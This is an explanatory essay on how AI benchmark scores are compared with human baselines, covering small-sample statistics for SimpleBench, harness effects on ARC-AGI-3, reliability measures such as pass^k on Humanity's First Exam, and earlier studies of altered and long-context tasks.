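SimpleBench shows how much can depend on a small human sample. It is a set of multiple-choice questions on everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, along with trick questions. The questions are easy for people to understand and were written to be hard for models. A similar, invented question might give a candle's burn rate, mention in passing that the room flooded to the ceiling at noon, and ask how tall the flame is at three o'clock.

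Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in its summary *SimpleBench* that the benchmark has 213 questions with six options each. The testers run a model five times on each question and average its accuracy. The standard prompt describes the model as an expert at reasoning that always picks the most realistic answer. This hint is useful on trick questions, so a fair comparison would give it to people too.

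In November 2025, the leaderboard in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* listed OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini at 10.7%, below the 16.7% expected from random guessing. This suggests that the tricks in the questions led the model to choose wrong answers more often than it would have by chance.

The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7%, from nine people. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, less than half that. In the November 2025 list, people scored above all 51 models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came closest with 76.4%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.4%. The newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko recorded that Claude Fable 5 took the lead among models in June 2026 with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 79.6%. SimpleBench's description still placed people ahead of every model at that point.

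By September 2026, models had passed the human baseline of 83.7%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a browser company, gives the leaderboard of 8 September, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%.

Tabbit also reports that the nine people were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and that each answered 25 questions chosen at random. Together they gave 225 answers, barely more than the number of questions. Tabbit says the group covered the whole set, which is possible only if the organisers divided the questions so that almost no question went to more than one person. If each person's 25 had been drawn independently at random, about a third of the questions would have gone unanswered.

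#### The standard error of the human score

Treat the 225 answers as independent for a moment. The standard error of the human score is then

√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) = 0.025

or 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 78.9% to 88.5%.

The answers are not really independent, because 25 of them come from each person. Someone who is alert to tricks will get most questions right, and someone in a hurry will miss many. Once we know how a person did on 24 questions, the 25th therefore tells us less than an answer from somebody new. Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between two answers from the same person, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If each person answers m questions, the variance of the average, which is the square of its standard error, grows by a factor called the design effect:

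1 + (m − 1)ρ

No value of ρ has been published for SimpleBench, so any value is an assumption. With ρ = 0.1 and m = 25, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The standard error grows by a factor of √3.4 ≈ 1.84, from 2.5 to 4.5 points, and the 225 answers carry about as much information as 66 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.1 implies that people differ quite a lot, with a standard deviation of about 12 points in their underlying accuracy. One person might be right 72% of the time in the long run and another 95%. If the standard deviation is about 8 points instead, ρ is 0.05 and the standard error is 3.7 points. The organisers could remove the need to assume a correlation by publishing the nine individual scores. The standard error would then be the standard deviation of those scores divided by the square root of nine.

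The next table shows how many standard errors separate each model's score from the human score. By convention, a difference of about two or more counts as unlikely to be due to chance.

| Model | Score | Difference from people | In standard errors, if answers are independent | In standard errors, if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 41.7% | −42.0 | 17.1 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% | −21.3 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
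| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% | −7.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% | −1.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | +2.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Nine people were enough to show that o1-preview was worse than people like them, but are too few to show that Claude Fable 5.1 is better. Its lead of 2.9 points is less than two standard errors even if the answers are independent. With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the 95% interval for the human score runs from 74.8% to 92.6%, and a stricter calculation that accounts for the small sample widens it to between 73% and 94%.

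For the same reason, nobody can date the moment when models caught up with people. A model first scored above the human baseline in September 2026, but that baseline is uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was clearly behind people in November 2025 if the answers are independent, but it may already have been level with them if ρ is 0.1.

The calculation so far covers only the 213 questions on the list. A broader claim about everyday reasoning also has to allow for luck in the choice of questions. Running each question five times doesn't remove that luck, since a model that gets a trick question wrong once will often get it wrong again. For a score of 86.6% on 213 questions, the model's standard error is at most 2.3 points. Combining this with the human 4.5 gives a standard error of √(4.5² + 2.3²), or about 5.1 points, for the difference between the two scores. The true error is probably somewhat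 lower, because people and models answered mostly the same questions, and an unusually hard set would lower both scores.

#### Which person the model has passed

Even if the human average were exactly 83.7%, a model at 86.6% would not be better than most people. Scores can't go above 100%, so a few people with very low scores pull the average below the median. If people's accuracy follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions, with the average and spread assumed above, the median person scores about 86%. Claude Fable 5.1 would then be about level with the median person, and close to half of the people would score higher.

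The benchmark's creator, Philip of the channel AI Explained, wrote in 2024 that English-speaking people can score over 90% on it. This is compatible with an average of 83.7%, since some people will score well above average. But to support a claim that models match careful people on these questions, a model would need to score above 90%, and the September 2026 leaders were more than three points short.

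Adding people would improve the baseline much more than adding questions per person. If the same nine people had each answered all 213 questions instead of 25, the standard error would have fallen only from 4.5 to 4.0 points, given the assumed spread between people, because nine people are still a small sample. Testing about 85 people on 25 questions each would reduce it to 1.5 points, just small enough for a lead of 2.9 points to reach the conventional threshold.

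## Experiments that change the conditions of the comparison

Testing more people makes a human baseline more precise, but it doesn't correct for differences in the conditions under which people and models took the test. If only one side has practised or can keep notes, the gap between the scores reflects that advantage as well as any difference in ability. Researchers can measure a condition's effect by changing it and rerunning the test.

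### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (having an ability) from performance (what someone does with it under particular conditions). A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". Performance can also exceed competence, as when a student passes an exam by cheating.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons of people and machines had neglected the distinction between performance and competence, which researchers who study infants and animals rely on. For example, babies know something about gravity, but they drop their toys as if they didn't because they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists can detect this knowledge with a puppet show, where babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting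 on a surface.

An experiment that allows for a limitation can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but didn't learn the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the competence for language.

Firestone's examples of machines come mostly from image recognition. One neural network had to choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why it labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. However, neither eyesight nor the choice of labels could explain why nine networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a trivial task for people.

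### Practice with nested sentences

An early case with language models concerned grammar. In "The dogs that the man who owns the farm feeds are hungry", the verb "are" must agree with "dogs", although two singular nouns come between them. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult agreements like this better than language models did.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) explain in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no instructions or examples. In 2023 Lampinen repeated the test with a few worked examples in the models' prompt, intended to match people's preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any that people had faced.

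The examples may have taught the models something they had lacked, but the training could have taught people something too, and the earlier study counted people's scores after training as evidence of human ability. Lampinen's result removes the reason for thinking that people were better at these sentences. It doesn't establish how well models or people would do without preparation, and a handful of examples is only roughly equivalent to a training session with feedback.

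### Demands that come from the test

The form of a question can also hide an ability. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) use "task demand" to mean a challenge unrelated to the ability being tested. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, but turning the sums into word problems adds a task demand because the solver must also understand a story.

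Hu and Frank gave 13 openly available models four kinds of task, each in a more and a less demanding format. For grammar, the more demanding format was a prompt asking which of two sentences was more correct, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the less demanding format, they checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability, without asking it a question. They made a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage.

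The remaining tasks were number patterns and trick problems. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. In these tasks, either the model wrote the answer itself or the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to a few listed answers.

The less demanding format generally gave better results, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. This link with size was statistically significant for every task except the trick problems. For all but word prediction, the researchers measured the gap in log odds:

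gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

where p₁ is the model's accuracy in the less demanding format and p₂ its accuracy in the more demanding one. Accuracies of 80% and 60%, for example, give a gap of 0.98.

Guessing could produce the same pattern when the easier format lists the answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the problems and guesses between two options on the rest. It scores k when it has to write the answer and (1 + k)/2 when it can choose. The gap in log-odds is ln((1 + k)/k), which falls from 2.4 when k is 0.1 to 0.75 when k is 0.9, even though writing the answer was no harder for the model. The grammar result is better evidence for the effect of task demands, because a model that guesses scores 50% in both formats.

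The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and none had been trained to follow instructions. Plain questions are probably much less of an obstacle for the leading models of 2026. Knowledge that doesn't show up in a model's answers also has limited practical value. A tenant who asks about a lease still gets bad advice if the model gives the right answer a high probability but writes the wrong one.

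### Which side a mismatch favours

Most of the conditions that a tester controls can favour either side. The table gives a common mismatch for each.

| Condition | Mismatch | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | People get a full briefing, and the model gets one sentence | People |
| Practice | The system trains on thousands of labelled answers, and people see 30 | Model |
| Examples | People see solved examples, and the model sees none | People |
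| Time | People have a deadline, and the model has no limit | Model |
| Tools | The model can run code, and people have no notepad | Model |
| Reasoning effort | The tester uses a low setting to save money | People |
| Answer format | A program rejects the model's correct answer over its layout, while an examiner reads people's answers | People |
| Tokens | The question is about single letters, which the model receives joined together in longer tokens | People |

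Giving a model more computation can change its answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that was given a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because something was too big, and had to fill in what that was. The model favoured "jars" when it ran few internal steps of computation, but favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", when it ran more. A test that allowed only a few steps would have suggested that the model couldn't understand the sentence.

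It isn't always clear whether a task requirement is a condition of the test or part of the ability being tested. In one kind of puzzle, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles, but Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool for running code, whereas people could look back at the alphabet on the page. Providing the tool would remove the problem with counting, but a program could then also do some of the reasoning. The tester has to decide beforehand whether "reasoning by analogy" includes keeping count.

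### ARC-AGI-3

In 2026, changing the conditions of the comparison raised a prominent score on ARC-AGI-3 from well below the human baseline to above it. The benchmark, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a set of 135 puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error.

A person sees a coloured picture on a screen. The model receives the same picture as a 64-by-64 text grid in which each entry stands for one of 16 colours. It replies with an action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell, and then receives the next grid.

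The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that reading a picture as 4,096 separate entries is not what limits models. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when researchers at Duke University supplied a better harness, even though the pictures still arrived as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues the opposite, that perception matters more than planning. Its game-playing system scored 59.4% on the public games without a briefing and a map, and 63.5% with them. These were single runs, so the four-point difference could be luck.

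#### What the human and model scores mean

At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize reported that humans could solve 100% of the games, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. These figures measure different things. The human figure means that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game completed every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. People completed the game in 145 of those attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

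The model's figure also depends on how many actions it took. For each level it completes, the score is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model used and h is the median number among people who completed that level. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A level can score at most 115%, and later levels count for more. By this measure, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The models of March were still far behind people, but the true gap was closer to 48 points than to 100.

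#### The effect of the harness

OpenAI attributed its models' low scores to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. At one character per cell, that limit leaves room for at most 42 grids.

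OpenAI changed both features by keeping the reasoning from one action to the next and compacting old text instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then began reporting scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model save notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness adds the company's own features for managing context, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for September's model on 55 private games.

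| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score depended heavily on the reasoning setting in the Standard harness but barely changed with it in the other harness. A likely reason is that a model that keeps its earlier conclusions has less to work out at each move. The better results also cost less, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run against $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

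OpenAI presented the 99.9% score as a sign that artificial general intelligence had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Comparing that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% would exaggerate the progress between the models, because the harness also changed. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with the one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

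#### What each score supports

The 70.3% score shows how GPT-6.2 Astra performs in a minimal harness and can be compared with other models' scores in the same harness. It isn't evidence that the remaining points are beyond the model's ability, since the model gained them when its context management changed.

The 100% score supports the claim that the model, together with OpenAI's context management, learns these games in about as few actions as the median person who completes them, or fewer. This is a high standard because the median leaves out everyone who got stuck. The claim is still mostly about average performance, since a very efficient level can make up for a slightly inefficient one in the same game. ARC Prize's more detailed results come close to supporting a claim about every task, because GPT-6 Astra, with the adapted harness at the max setting, used fewer actions than the human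 baseline on 96.0% of levels.

One remaining mismatch favours the models. People received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved, and had about 20 minutes per game, so they had little reason to limit their key presses. Neither people nor models knew the scoring rule, but the models could reason at length before each move without losing points. People might have used fewer actions if they had been paid to do so.

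These results also go beyond bounded text tasks. One of GPT-6 Astra's notes comes from frame 708 of a game. At one token per cell, the grids up to that point amount to about 2.9 million tokens, nearly three times the model's context window. A single short level would fit in the window, but over a long game the test also measures how well the harness and the model preserve important information.

### Identical conditions or the best conditions for each

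ARC Prize originally argued for a single minimal harness because a generally intelligent system shouldn't need people to prepare it for a new task. Specialised harnesses can contain much of their designers' intelligence. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. A common harness also stops each company from choosing the conditions that favour its own model. When OpenAI published its July results, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported.

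OpenAI argues that no test measures a model alone, so testers should use the settings that customers use. It trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, and ChatGPT uses both. Firestone similarly argues that identical conditions are not always fair. For example, psychologists who study how different species learn from rewards give rats water and human adults money, because money does not motivate rats.

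For a comparison with people, OpenAI has the better argument. A person playing one of these games remembers what she worked out two moves ago, so a harness that deletes the model's reasoning imposes a limit that no human tester faced. ARC Prize's objection to specialised harnesses applies to code written for these particular games, but not to the two settings, which weren't made for ARC-AGI-3. Tools raise a separate problem. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs, and noted that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

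It is hard to know when to stop searching for the "best conditions", since testers can always try another prompt. They can limit the search by fixing the elicitation budget in advance and developing the prompt on questions that aren't in the test. They should also make a comparable effort for people, which they rarely do. A company may spend months improving a model's harness, while the people in the baseline get one attempt and no practice.

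Human mistakes need the same treatment as the model's. Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies the term to tests of neural networks. In grammar tests, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), this could mean demanding near-perfect accuracy from a model while dismissing people's errors as slips. If a tester excuses a wrong answer because the solicitor who gave it was tired, the solicitor's score no longer reflects the work a client would have got that day, and it isn't a fair standard for a model whose every error counts.

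## Easy questions asked repeatedly and in small variations

A model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, because the software that runs it normally picks each token partly at random. One correct answer shows that the model can get the question right, but not how often it will. Even 20 correct answers in a row don't rule out a substantial error rate, since a model that errs on 14% of attempts would still produce such a run about 5% of the time.

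Models need to answer easy questions reliably, because people don't want to check simple answers, such as a count of seven items. On hard problems an occasional success may be enough, because a mathematician can check the proofs and throw away the bad ones. Researchers measure reliability, meaning how consistently a model gives correct answers, by asking the same question several times or by changing its details.

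### Success once, at least once and every time

Pass@1 is the chance of success in one attempt. Pass@k is the chance of success in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the chance of success in all k. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where an airline's system has to handle the same request properly every time. Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked.

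Imagine two models that each average 90% on a set of 100 questions. Model A has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. Model B always gets the same 90 right and the other ten wrong.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 99.99% | 90% |
| pass^4 | 65.6% | 90% |
| pass^16 | 18.5% | 90% |

These models get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. Asking Model A several times and taking the majority answer improves the results. Asking Model B again doesn't help, so its users need to find out which questions to avoid. Real models fall somewhere between the two. For a model with an average accuracy of p, pass^k lies between p^k and p, and it equals p^k when all questions are equally hard for the model.

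To estimate these measures, a tester runs each question n times and counts the correct answers, c. Yao and colleagues' estimates for one question are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The tester then averages over all the questions. If a model gets five of six attempts right, its estimated pass@4 is 100%, because any four of those attempts include a correct one. Its estimated pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33%.

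In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt but only about 25% in all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have completed only about 2% of them all eight times, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Newer models still have this gap on similar work. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step work with software tools, the top-scoring model, Kimi-K3, completed 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 58.8% all three times. Such failures are hard to trace when a model uses tools, and have fewer possible causes when the task is a one-line question with a one-line answer.

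### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026. It has 544 elementary prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 narrow skills. Of these, 228 prompts in 57 families are text only, and the other 316 come with a picture. In one picture prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. Some text prompts require the model to manipulate symbols by a rule while ignoring their meaning, or to follow a format that conflicts with how it usually answers.

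Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared social media posts about models' elementary mistakes. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts, used it to identify 23 skills, and then wrote new "seed" questions for each skill. They selected the seeds in May and June 2026. Each seed had to test a single skill, and at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong, a quality they call "shock value". In all, 321 seeds met these requirements.

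Each family of prompts in the final exam has a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private so that companies can't train their models on the answers.

The scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary easy questions, because the seeds are questions that some model had failed. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability, which needs questions representative of what particular users will ask. Humanity's First Exam is mainly a test for faults, so an office manager can't infer from its scores how often a model will fail on her staff's questions.

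#### Sixteen correct answers

Google DeepMind ran each prompt six times, without web search or code. The main measure, family pass^4, requires four correct answers to each of the four prompts in a family, or 16 in total. If Kelly and colleagues estimate it with the τ-bench formula, one wrong answer among a family's 24 runs lowers the family's score from 100% to 33%.

The top five of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra was first on both measures, with 97.8% and 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The family pass^4 scores are somewhat imprecise because they are based on only 136 families, and Astra's has a standard error of up to 2.3 points.

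The drop from 97% to 85.8% looks large, but independent errors would have caused a much larger one. A model that is right 97% of the time on every prompt, with each error independent of the others, would get 16 answers in a row right only

0.97^16 = 0.61

or 61% of the time. For Astra's 97.8%, the same calculation gives 70%, against an actual 92.4%. The errors must therefore cluster on particular prompts or families.

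The published scores also show how strong the clustering is. At 97% accuracy, a set of 16 answers contains 16 × 0.03 = 0.48 errors on average. All of these errors are in the 14.2% of sets that fail, so a failed set contains an average of 0.48 / 0.142, or about 3.4 errors. If errors were independent, the average would be 1.2. Astra's failed sets contain about 4.6 errors on average, which is more than a quarter of the answers.

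But the leading models aren't as predictable as Model B. The same five scored 100% on family pass@4, the lenient counterpart of the main measure, so no family was completely beyond them. In the terms Firestone borrowed from cognitive science, most of these failures look like lapses in performance rather than a lack of competence, but a user who asks only once can still get a wrong answer.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, gives the common warning that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks if its errors accumulate. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy per step would complete a 23-step job slightly less than half the time. When errors cluster, that figure is too low for a job made up of steps the model handles well, and too high for a job that includes even one step of a kind it often gets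 wrong.

#### Text and images

Much of the weakness is with pictures, which are outside bounded text tasks. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for another 23%.

Visual errors occur only on prompts with pictures, so text prompts can account for at most the remaining 27% of errors, although they make up 42% of the exam. If that split holds for a model with 97% overall accuracy, its error rate is at most 1.9% on text prompts and at least 3.8% on prompts with pictures. If text errors also cluster as much as other errors do, the leading models would pass at least about 91% of the text families, compared with 85.8% of all families.

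The leading models' true text scores may be higher still. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before answering helped far more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual perception, and the leading models can do a lot of it. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months, and invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

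### Likely and unlikely answers

Researchers were changing the details of easy questions well before 2026, and their results are still used as evidence of what models can't do. Models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, so in *Embers of autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues expected them to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in a task where likelihood should make no difference.

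One test of GPT-4 used a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". Decoding follows the same mechanical steps whatever the message, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

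GPT-4 was also more accurate when a task was more common. It got 42% of sentences right in the most common version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% in a rare version that was no more complex. It applied the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit better than a similar formula with no special use.

McCoy and colleagues argued that unlikely answers are harder for language models, not impossible, so they simply asked for the answer. They noted that step-by-step reasoning, which current models usually do, can raise accuracy substantially. The closest recent test is the eight families in Humanity's First Exam that require manipulating symbols strictly by rule, and the top five models could solve every family in the exam at least once. GPT-4's 13% is therefore a poor guide to current models, although they could still have a smaller advantage on likely sentences.

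People may have a similar bias. Someone who has decoded "the meeting is at" will be tempted to guess the rest, and will guess wrong more often if the message is odd. Comparing models with people would require testing both on ordinary and odd sentences.

### Altered arithmetic problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K into templates and made 50 versions of each, or 5,000 problems in all. The versions of a problem had different names and numbers but took the same steps to solve. They tested 25 models, many of them small.

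Changing the names had little effect on accuracy, but changing the numbers lowered it. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the scores on the altered ones. One explanation is contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers were in the training data. A model that had partly memorised a problem would lose that advantage when the numbers changed.

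Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasised how much each model's score varied across the 50 versions of the test. The gap between the best and worst version was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone could explain gaps of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 versions will typically be about 18 points apart. The spread shows that these models were unreliable, since they solved some versions of a problem and failed others, but it isn't evidence that particular numbers confused them.

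In the most striking result, adding a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%. For example, a question might ask how many pencils remain in a box and mention that six of them are shorter than the rest, and a solver might wrongly subtract the six. Including solved examples of the same question in the prompt didn't fix the problem.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning. Their own results made this hard to apply to all models, because GPT-4o, among the strongest they tested, lost a negligible amount of accuracy when the names and numbers changed. Since then, models have reached the gold-medal standard on new olympiad problems, which they could not have done by copying the steps of familiar school exercises. Humanity's First Exam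 confirms that small variations still cause some failures, but the leading models now fail on only a few families of questions in a set chosen for difficulty. Adding an irrelevant clause is a different kind of change, and the 2024 figure shouldn't be quoted as a measure of today's models.

### BrainBench

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 short questions about everyday reasoning, five for each of 20 kinds of trap. In one, the internet connection is down and the model must choose between googling the troubleshooting steps and calling the provider. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, was right 80.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, up from 39.7% for GPT-4o.

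Tang also reports consistency, the share of questions that a model got right in every run. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.0%. The paper lists ten runs per question but also 300 responses per model, which would be three runs per question. The detailed results point to three, because they include a change of 26.7 points on a group of five questions. That is four answers out of 15, and no whole number of answers out of 50 could produce it. The consistency figure is therefore pass^3, which is easier to achieve than pass^10. If its errors were independent, Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored 52% at the same accuracy, so the errors again cluster on particular questions.

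Tang acknowledges that the benchmark has no formal human baseline. The questions are supposed to be trivial for people, and many are, but others are debatable. In one, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the question is whether to walk or sail there. The official answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock, but a cautious owner might walk over first to ask whether the dock can take the boat.

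All eight models answered three of the questions wrong in every run. The models may share a blind spot, or the official answers may be wrong or ambiguous. Asking 50 people the same three questions would largely settle which. Without human answers, BrainBench is useful for comparing models, but it can't support a claim that people do better. Its results date from March 2026, and scores on the similar SimpleBench questions have risen since then.

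### People also slip

People also make silly mistakes on easy questions. They miscount, skip a word or answer the question they expected. Comparing models with people in these experiments therefore requires error rates for both, because a person who slips once in a thousand questions is more reliable than a model that fails once in 40.

In Humanity's First Exam, Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters correctly answered each seed question in the final set. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which implies that on about 37% of the seeds, one of the four was wrong. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts.

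Comparing these scores directly is unfair to both the people and the models. The models' scores cover the variations as well as the seeds. Removing questions that two or more raters missed raised the human score, and choosing questions that models had failed lowered the models' scores. Some of the raters' errors may also come from haste or ambiguous questions. Still, the results don't support the idea that ordinary people are more reliable than the leading models on these prompts, and the evidence from single attempts leans in the models' favor.

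The raters' 90.8% can't be compared with Astra's 92.4% on family pass^4 either, because the human figure is for one attempt at each seed. Few people would do well on the stricter measure. Someone who slips at random once in 50 answers would get 16 in a row right only 72% of the time. Matching Astra would require an error rate of about one in 200.

Memory is the first problem in testing people repeatedly. A person who gets the same puzzle four times in an hour will mostly repeat her first answer, right or wrong, whereas a model starts each run afresh. For people, variations are therefore better than exact repeats, and the tester should spread them over several days and mix them with unrelated questions.

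The same person also has to answer every prompt in a family. If four people each answer one prompt, a failed family may only mean that one of them was careless, and the result doesn't describe any one person. The tester should score each person separately and report the distribution of scores.

Fatigue limits how many questions a person can answer. Sixteen answers for each of 136 families comes to 2,176 answers, or about 12 hours at 20 seconds each. At the same pace, one attempt at each of the 228 text prompts would take 76 minutes, which a volunteer could manage in a few short sessions. The tester could score people and models on the share of families in which all four answers were right. The tester should tell both in advance that accuracy matters more than speed, and let people check their answers before submitting them, as models can while they reason.

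Such a test could also show whether people's errors cluster as much as models' do, which affects how well repeating a task catches mistakes. If a clerk miscounts because her attention wandered, she will probably get it right on a second count. A model that fails on a particular kind of prompt is more likely to make the same mistake again, so running it twice is a weaker check.

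## Experiments with long documents

A model has little to overlook in a short puzzle, but the answer to a question about a lease, a company report or a novel may depend on a sentence 200 pages in.

Even if the whole document fits in the context window, the relevant sentence competes with all the other text for influence on each token of the answer. Training prepares models poorly for this, because ordinary writing seldom links passages hundreds of pages apart. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, describe two earlier findings. One, from 2024, was that models did worse when the key information was in the middle of a text than when it was near either end. The other, from 2025, was that accuracy fell as texts got longer, even when models had found the right information.

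To isolate the effect of length, experimenters keep the question and the relevant passage fixed and change the amount of other text. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, they insert one sentence into unrelated text and vary the text's length and the sentence's position. With real documents, they can test the model on the relevant pages alone and then on the whole document.

Difficulty also depends on how much of the document a question requires. Finding the rent in a lease requires only one clause. Working out the last day for giving notice may require combining a definition on page 2, a date on page 40 and a schedule at the end. Deciding whether a novel's narrator knew about the murder all along may require the whole book. A model that always finds the rent may still fail at the other two tasks.

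### Finding a fact and using it

Simple needle tests are easy partly because the question often shares words with the needle. NoLiMa, a benchmark from 2025, removes this clue, and in October 2026 Banerjee and colleagues adapted it. In one of their needles, a character called Stuart is vegan. A model can be asked directly which character can't eat fish-based meals, or indirectly which character can't eat brandade. To answer the indirect question, it also has to know that brandade contains salt cod.

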